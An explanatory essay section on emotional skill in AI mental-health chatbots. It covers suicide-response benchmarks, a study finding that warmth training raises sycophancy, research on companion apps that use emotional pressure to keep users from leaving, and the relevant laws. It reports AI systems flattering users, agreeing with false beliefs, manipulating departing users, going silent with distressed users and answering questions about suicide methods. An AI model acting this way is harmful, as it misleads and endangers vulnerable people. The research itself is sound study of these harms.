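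Suppose that after 12 weeks, PHQ-9 scores have fallen by 7 points with the manual and high empathy, 5 with the manual and low empathy, 4 with high empathy alone and 3 with neither. The manual's average effect is (7 + 5)/2 − (4 + 3)/2 = 2.5 points, and the average effect of empathy is (7 + 4)/2 − (5 + 3)/2 = 1.5 points. But empathy adds 2 points to the improvement with the manual and only 1 without it, so the two work better together. We would expect this difference, called an interaction, if empathy helps mainly by getting people to do the exercises.

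The trial would need about 800 people with complete results to detect an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or a little over one point on the PHQ-9. That means recruiting over 1,300 if 40% of them stop answering. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 takes about four times as many. A company with millions of users could find that many people fairly easily. A fifth group given a CBT workbook would show whether any of the versions is better than reading one. The researchers should also recruit older people, because Woebot's and Kai's participants were students in their early twenties and the average Ash user was about 42.

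The PHQ-9 could be the main outcome, backed up by an interview with a clinician who doesn't know which version the person used. Anxiety, loneliness, time spent with other people and everyday activities such as eating proper meals also matter, as do dropout, crises and the number of people who get worse. This design varies the empathy users see but not the model's ability to understand them. To test understanding, the researchers could withhold the record of earlier conversations from some of the warm versions, which would then offer the widower sympathy without any information about his wife.

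Everyone should lose access to the chatbot after 12 weeks and answer the questionnaires again at six and twelve months. The widower might keep using what he learned from the manual to plan his evenings, but the comfort of a sympathetic chatbot might end when he loses access to it.

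## What harm comes from too little or too much emotional skill?

Researchers worry about two kinds of harm. A system with too little emotional skill may not notice that a user is thinking of suicide, or may notice and do nothing useful. A system that is good at seeming warm may agree with users' mistakes, or exploit their feelings to keep them talking. Averages can hide both kinds of harm. The largest trial of an AI therapy tool had 995 participants, which is enough to measure an average change in anxiety but not to detect a serious harm that affects one user in several thousand.

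Nobody knows how common either kind of harm is. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 papers. The 32 that discuss harms in general terms name 22 types, including false medical information, emotional dependence and the sudden shutdown of a service that someone relies on. Diel and colleagues conclude that the rates of these harms, and their effects on users, remain unclear. Another 29 papers tested chatbots for mental health support, but 18 of them used invented cases. Such tests can reveal a model's mistakes, but not how often real users get bad replies or what they do afterwards. None of the 20 studies of counselling chatbots in *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* systematically checked its model's safety in high-risk situations.

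Even a low error rate could affect many people. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. If ChatGPT mishandled one in a hundred of these cases, over 10,000 people would be affected.

### Missed signs and missing help

*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes the death of a 29-year-old woman who had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts, but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. We can't tell from one case whether better replies would have saved her, but when someone confides only in a chatbot, nobody else has the chance to notice that they are at risk.

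Many older chatbots handled suicide risk badly. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that 48% of the 29 chatbot apps tested by Pichowicz and colleagues never directed a suicidal user to emergency services. It also reports that both ChatGPT and Claude gave direct answers to questions about which methods of suicide are most often fatal. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* found complaints about poor crisis detection in 21 of 27 studies, but this doesn't show how often chatbots miss crises.

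*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that chatbots have become much better at responding to plain statements such as "I want to end it". Veiled statements are harder, such as one from a test the review describes, in which researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity". The widower might be vaguer still, and ask how to cancel his newspaper and find a home for the cat by Friday. A literal answer would give him two phone numbers, but the system should find out whether he is moving in with his daughter, for example, or putting his affairs in order before suicide.

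*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 recent models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, decided what a good reply to each conversation should do, and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. For example, a good reply to the widower might need to give him a crisis line (20), suggest that he ring his daughter tonight (15), recognise his despair (10) and avoid lecturing him (5). A reply that only says how painful this must be would earn points for the last two items, or 15 out of 50 (30%).

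The median model earned 71% and the best 88%. The scores for different kinds of item varied a lot.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98% | 99% |
| Avoid harmful content | 95% | 97% |
| Show compassion | 85% | 97% |
| Recognise the crisis | 83% | 93% |
| Point to practical help | 70% | 87% |
| Calm the situation | 46% | 75% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8% | 85% |

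The low score for disclaimers may not matter much, because the software that drafted the lists put a disclaimer in every one and clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply contained one. It is more worrying that models often recognised a crisis and then offered incomplete help. In 35% of the conversations where a model met every item for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one item for practical help. Several models scored above 85% for compassion and below 50% for calming the situation. Replies were hardly any better when the user was already acting on a plan than when he was only considering one.

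Most of these failures were partial. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them and found that 77% of the replies named a crisis line or an emergency service, while 5.5% of the conversations contained no route to human help. The scoring was strict because it counted only the last reply, and some models had given the number earlier. It also favoured long answers. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, which is a lot to read in a crisis. After an adjustment for length, that model would fall to seventh place.

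*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. The researchers tested 33 models, in 125 configurations, on 200 simulated patients whose problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and drug use. Conversations could last 20 turns, so a model had more chances to respond well. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100. The average was 99.8 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring risk, which means asking the patient more about it, such as what might protect him. The worst configuration scored 22 for exploring risk. GPT-4o played the patients and did the scoring. Its scores agreed well with clinicians', but the researchers could check how realistic its patients were only against real conversations with people who were not at risk.

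The two tests measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. The best current models rarely give a suicidal user a terrible response, and they usually detect that something is wrong. They are less reliable at following up with questions and arranging the right help.

Long conversations make this harder. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, found that the course of a conversation can make models worse than clinicians at detecting suicidal thoughts. Some models also withdraw when a user most needs them. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites a study by Judd and colleagues in which an open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of risk. In DistressBench, one model gave no reply in 34% of conversations with increasingly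 agitated users, apparently because of a safety filter, but it almost always answered users who were planning suicide. A test that only checks whether a model refuses would count those missing replies as successes.

Help can also fail outside the conversation. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that the product's alerts to parents did not work properly. Similarly, a care aid that recognises the widower's despair may still leave him without help if its message never reaches the nurse.

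### Warmer and less accurate

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how training models to sound warmer affects their factual accuracy. The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, and used GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

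The warm models made more mistakes, particularly when the user was sad or wrong.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

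The widower could easily send a message like the ones in the bottom row. He might write that he feels low and supposes he can stop taking his blood pressure tablets now that he eats so little. A warm model would be more likely than the original model to tell him he is right.

To test other explanations, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. These models stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so the warmth, or something that came with it, probably caused the errors. Just telling a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. All but one small warm model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the errors.

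The experiment used questions with clear right answers, and commercial companions may be trained more carefully. The models learned to sound caring, but nothing in their training would have made them better at working out what a user felt, so the results don't show that emotional understanding makes a model less truthful. They fit the finding that strengthening the "loving" vector in Claude made it more sycophantic.

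Poor understanding can lead to sycophancy, because a model can't challenge a belief it hasn't detected. Diel and colleagues cite tests by Yeung and colleagues in which chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions that users hinted at than ones they stated openly. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that sycophancy also depends partly on how certain the user claims to be, so two people with the same mistaken idea may get different answers.

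### When the user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now."

Two coders looked for replies that used emotional pressure to delay the user. They found it in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37% across these five apps. They found no such replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing. Because the users were simulated and the chats were short, these figures may not match what long-term users see.

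De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
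|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that she has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Says she needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |

People stayed because the hint made them curious or because some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had just pretended to hold them by the arm. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

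An extra minute and a half is a minor harm, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's mental health suffered. The last column is more troubling. The clingy replies annoyed people, so a company has some reason to avoid them. But the hint kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit, so a company that tracked only usage and cancellations would see no reason to remove it.

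These tricks take little emotional understanding, because the same line works on almost anyone. A companion that understood the widower could do more harm. If he believes there is no point in doing a thing unless somebody needs him to, he would find it hard to leave a companion that told him "I need you."

Developers can't solve this by training a companion to let everyone go at once, because a goodbye can also be a warning sign of suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* reports that few of six leading models consistently kept the conversation open with people in crisis. The clinicians in that study regarded doing so as part of a safe response. When the widower says "Goodnight, then", he usually means that he is going to bed. But if he has just found a home for the cat, he may be preparing for his death, and the companion should ask what he means. The companion needs emotional understanding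 to tell these situations apart, and its developer has to want it to use that understanding for the widower's benefit.

### How approval and engagement can lead to both

Training a model to win approval can make it flattering and careless about risk. Suppose that 100 people send messages like the widower's and that two of them are in danger. The model can offer sympathy alone or also ask about suicide. If the question lowers the rating by half a point among the 98 who find it intrusive and raises it by two points among the two who need it, the average falls by 0.45 points. Training on those ratings would make the model ask less often, although asking might save a life. It would also make the model more likely to tell the other 98 that they are right.

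Selecting for engagement has a similar effect. By the table's figures, 1,000 neutral farewells would lead to about 230 further messages, and 1,000 hints to about 3,600. A company that tested different farewells and kept the one that got the most messages would end up with the hint, even if nobody there had decided to manipulate anyone. De Freitas and colleagues point out that many companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, all of which reward longer use. But they don't show how the apps came to write these farewells. Some may come from romantic fiction in the training text or from the characters' descriptions.

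The heaviest users may also be the most vulnerable. Diel and colleagues cite a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. If that pattern holds generally, a company that optimises for heavy use will learn a lot from people who use the product to escape their troubles.

Approval and engagement don't fully explain the harm, since Ibrahim and colleagues used no ratings. They suggest that kindness and honesty often conflict in what people write, so a model that learns to sound kind may also learn to tell white lies. They also suggest that ratings may contribute, because the people who judge replies during training may reward warmth over correctness.

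Rein and colleagues found some evidence that models leave out help for reasons other than lack of knowledge. They showed each model one of its own replies that had missed an item, alongside a reply that included it, and asked which was the better message to send. About 85% of the lost marks came from items that a model could identify when told what to look for, but where it did not favour the reply that included the item. Models often generated arguments for leaving out the practical help. Training on approval could produce this preference. But a short reply may also suit some users better than a list of phone numbers, and the experiment can't show which reply would have helped more.

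### Can a manual restrain these harms?

In principle, CBT counters most of these harms. Where a sycophantic model agrees with the widower that there is no point in cooking for one, a CBT therapist helps him weigh the evidence and try cooking on two evenings. The therapist also agrees goals with him and works towards ending the therapy, whereas a company that profits from his attachment to a companion has no reason to end it. CBT manuals also call for therapists to follow up even slight signs of suicidal thoughts, and failing to do this was the most common failure among weaker models in K-Bench.

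The evidence that manuals have this effect on models is thin. In K-Bench, therapeutic prompts mostly helped weaker models. Neither CBT training alone in TherapyGym nor the clinical guidelines in Moore and colleagues' prompt made models reliably safe. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm, honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. CBT's sample dialogues contain many of these, including the newspaper experiment. Nobody yet knows whether training on such examples would keep a warm model accurate.

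A manual also doesn't change what a company optimises for. A subscription app could follow CBT faithfully in every session and still propose a new goal each time the widower reached the last one. The manual would support each exercise, but not treatment that never ends. Flourish's clean record may be due as much to its business as to its design. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time of the study. But we can't separate the two explanations with only one app.

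A stronger objection is that therapy's techniques are themselves tools of persuasion. Yudkowsky's complaint about gentle questions applies more strongly to motivational interviewing, which gets people to talk themselves into a change. Suppose the widower wants to cancel his subscription. The app could ask what their evenings together have given him, and what six o'clock would be like without them. A good therapist asks open, sympathetic questions like these. The app's case formulation, if it kept one, would list the beliefs that hurt him most. Some of the papers in Diel and colleagues' review warn that chatbots could use the negative thoughts people share to manipulate them.

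Withholding manuals from developers would do little to prevent this. Current models have already been trained on a great deal of text about therapy and sales, and the most effective farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments used a technique common in soap operas. A therapist can use the same techniques as the app, but she also has a supervisor, a professional code and a licence that she can lose, and she usually has other patients waiting. Clinical manuals are written for people who work under these restraints, and can't supply them to an app.

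### Laws that pull in different directions

Law can put some pressure on a company's incentives, but lawmakers disagree about whether AI should read emotions at all.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". The act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. This gives companies a reason to call their products wellbeing apps, which could leave the widower with much the same conversation and fewer safeguards.

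California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires some emotional skill. To run a companion chatbot there, a company must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A filter for words like "suicide" would catch the plainest cases but miss the widower's question about the cat. For users it knows are minors, the company must also give reminders at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI.

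Courts may add to the pressure. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions and had assisted or failed to discourage suicide.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI that went much further in asking companies to read emotion. Providers would have to recognise users' emotional states, assess their dependence, and step in when they showed extreme emotion or addiction. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user explicitly spoke of suicide. Providers would be barred from obstructing users who want to leave an emotional companion, which would cover the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found. The draft would also forbid a service from imitating an older user's relatives, so no app could offer to play the widower's wife. But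 to comply, a company would have to monitor its users' feelings closely, and it could use the same information to keep them attached.

The European Union's AI Act treats emotion recognition as a danger in itself at work and in schools, where it has banned systems that infer emotions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home could not use software to track its nurses' moods from their voices, for example. The Act's definition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. It would cover a device in the widower's kitchen that inferred sadness from his tone of voice, but not a chatbot that inferred it from his typed message. The ban would not apply to the device in his home, but the Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires the company to tell him about the emotion recognition. The Act also bans AI that causes significant harm by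 manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, though it could be hard to show that a string of clingy farewells meets that standard.

These laws might also help fill the gap that Diel and colleagues describe. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will give the public a count of the crises that companion chatbots detected, but the count will leave out any they missed.
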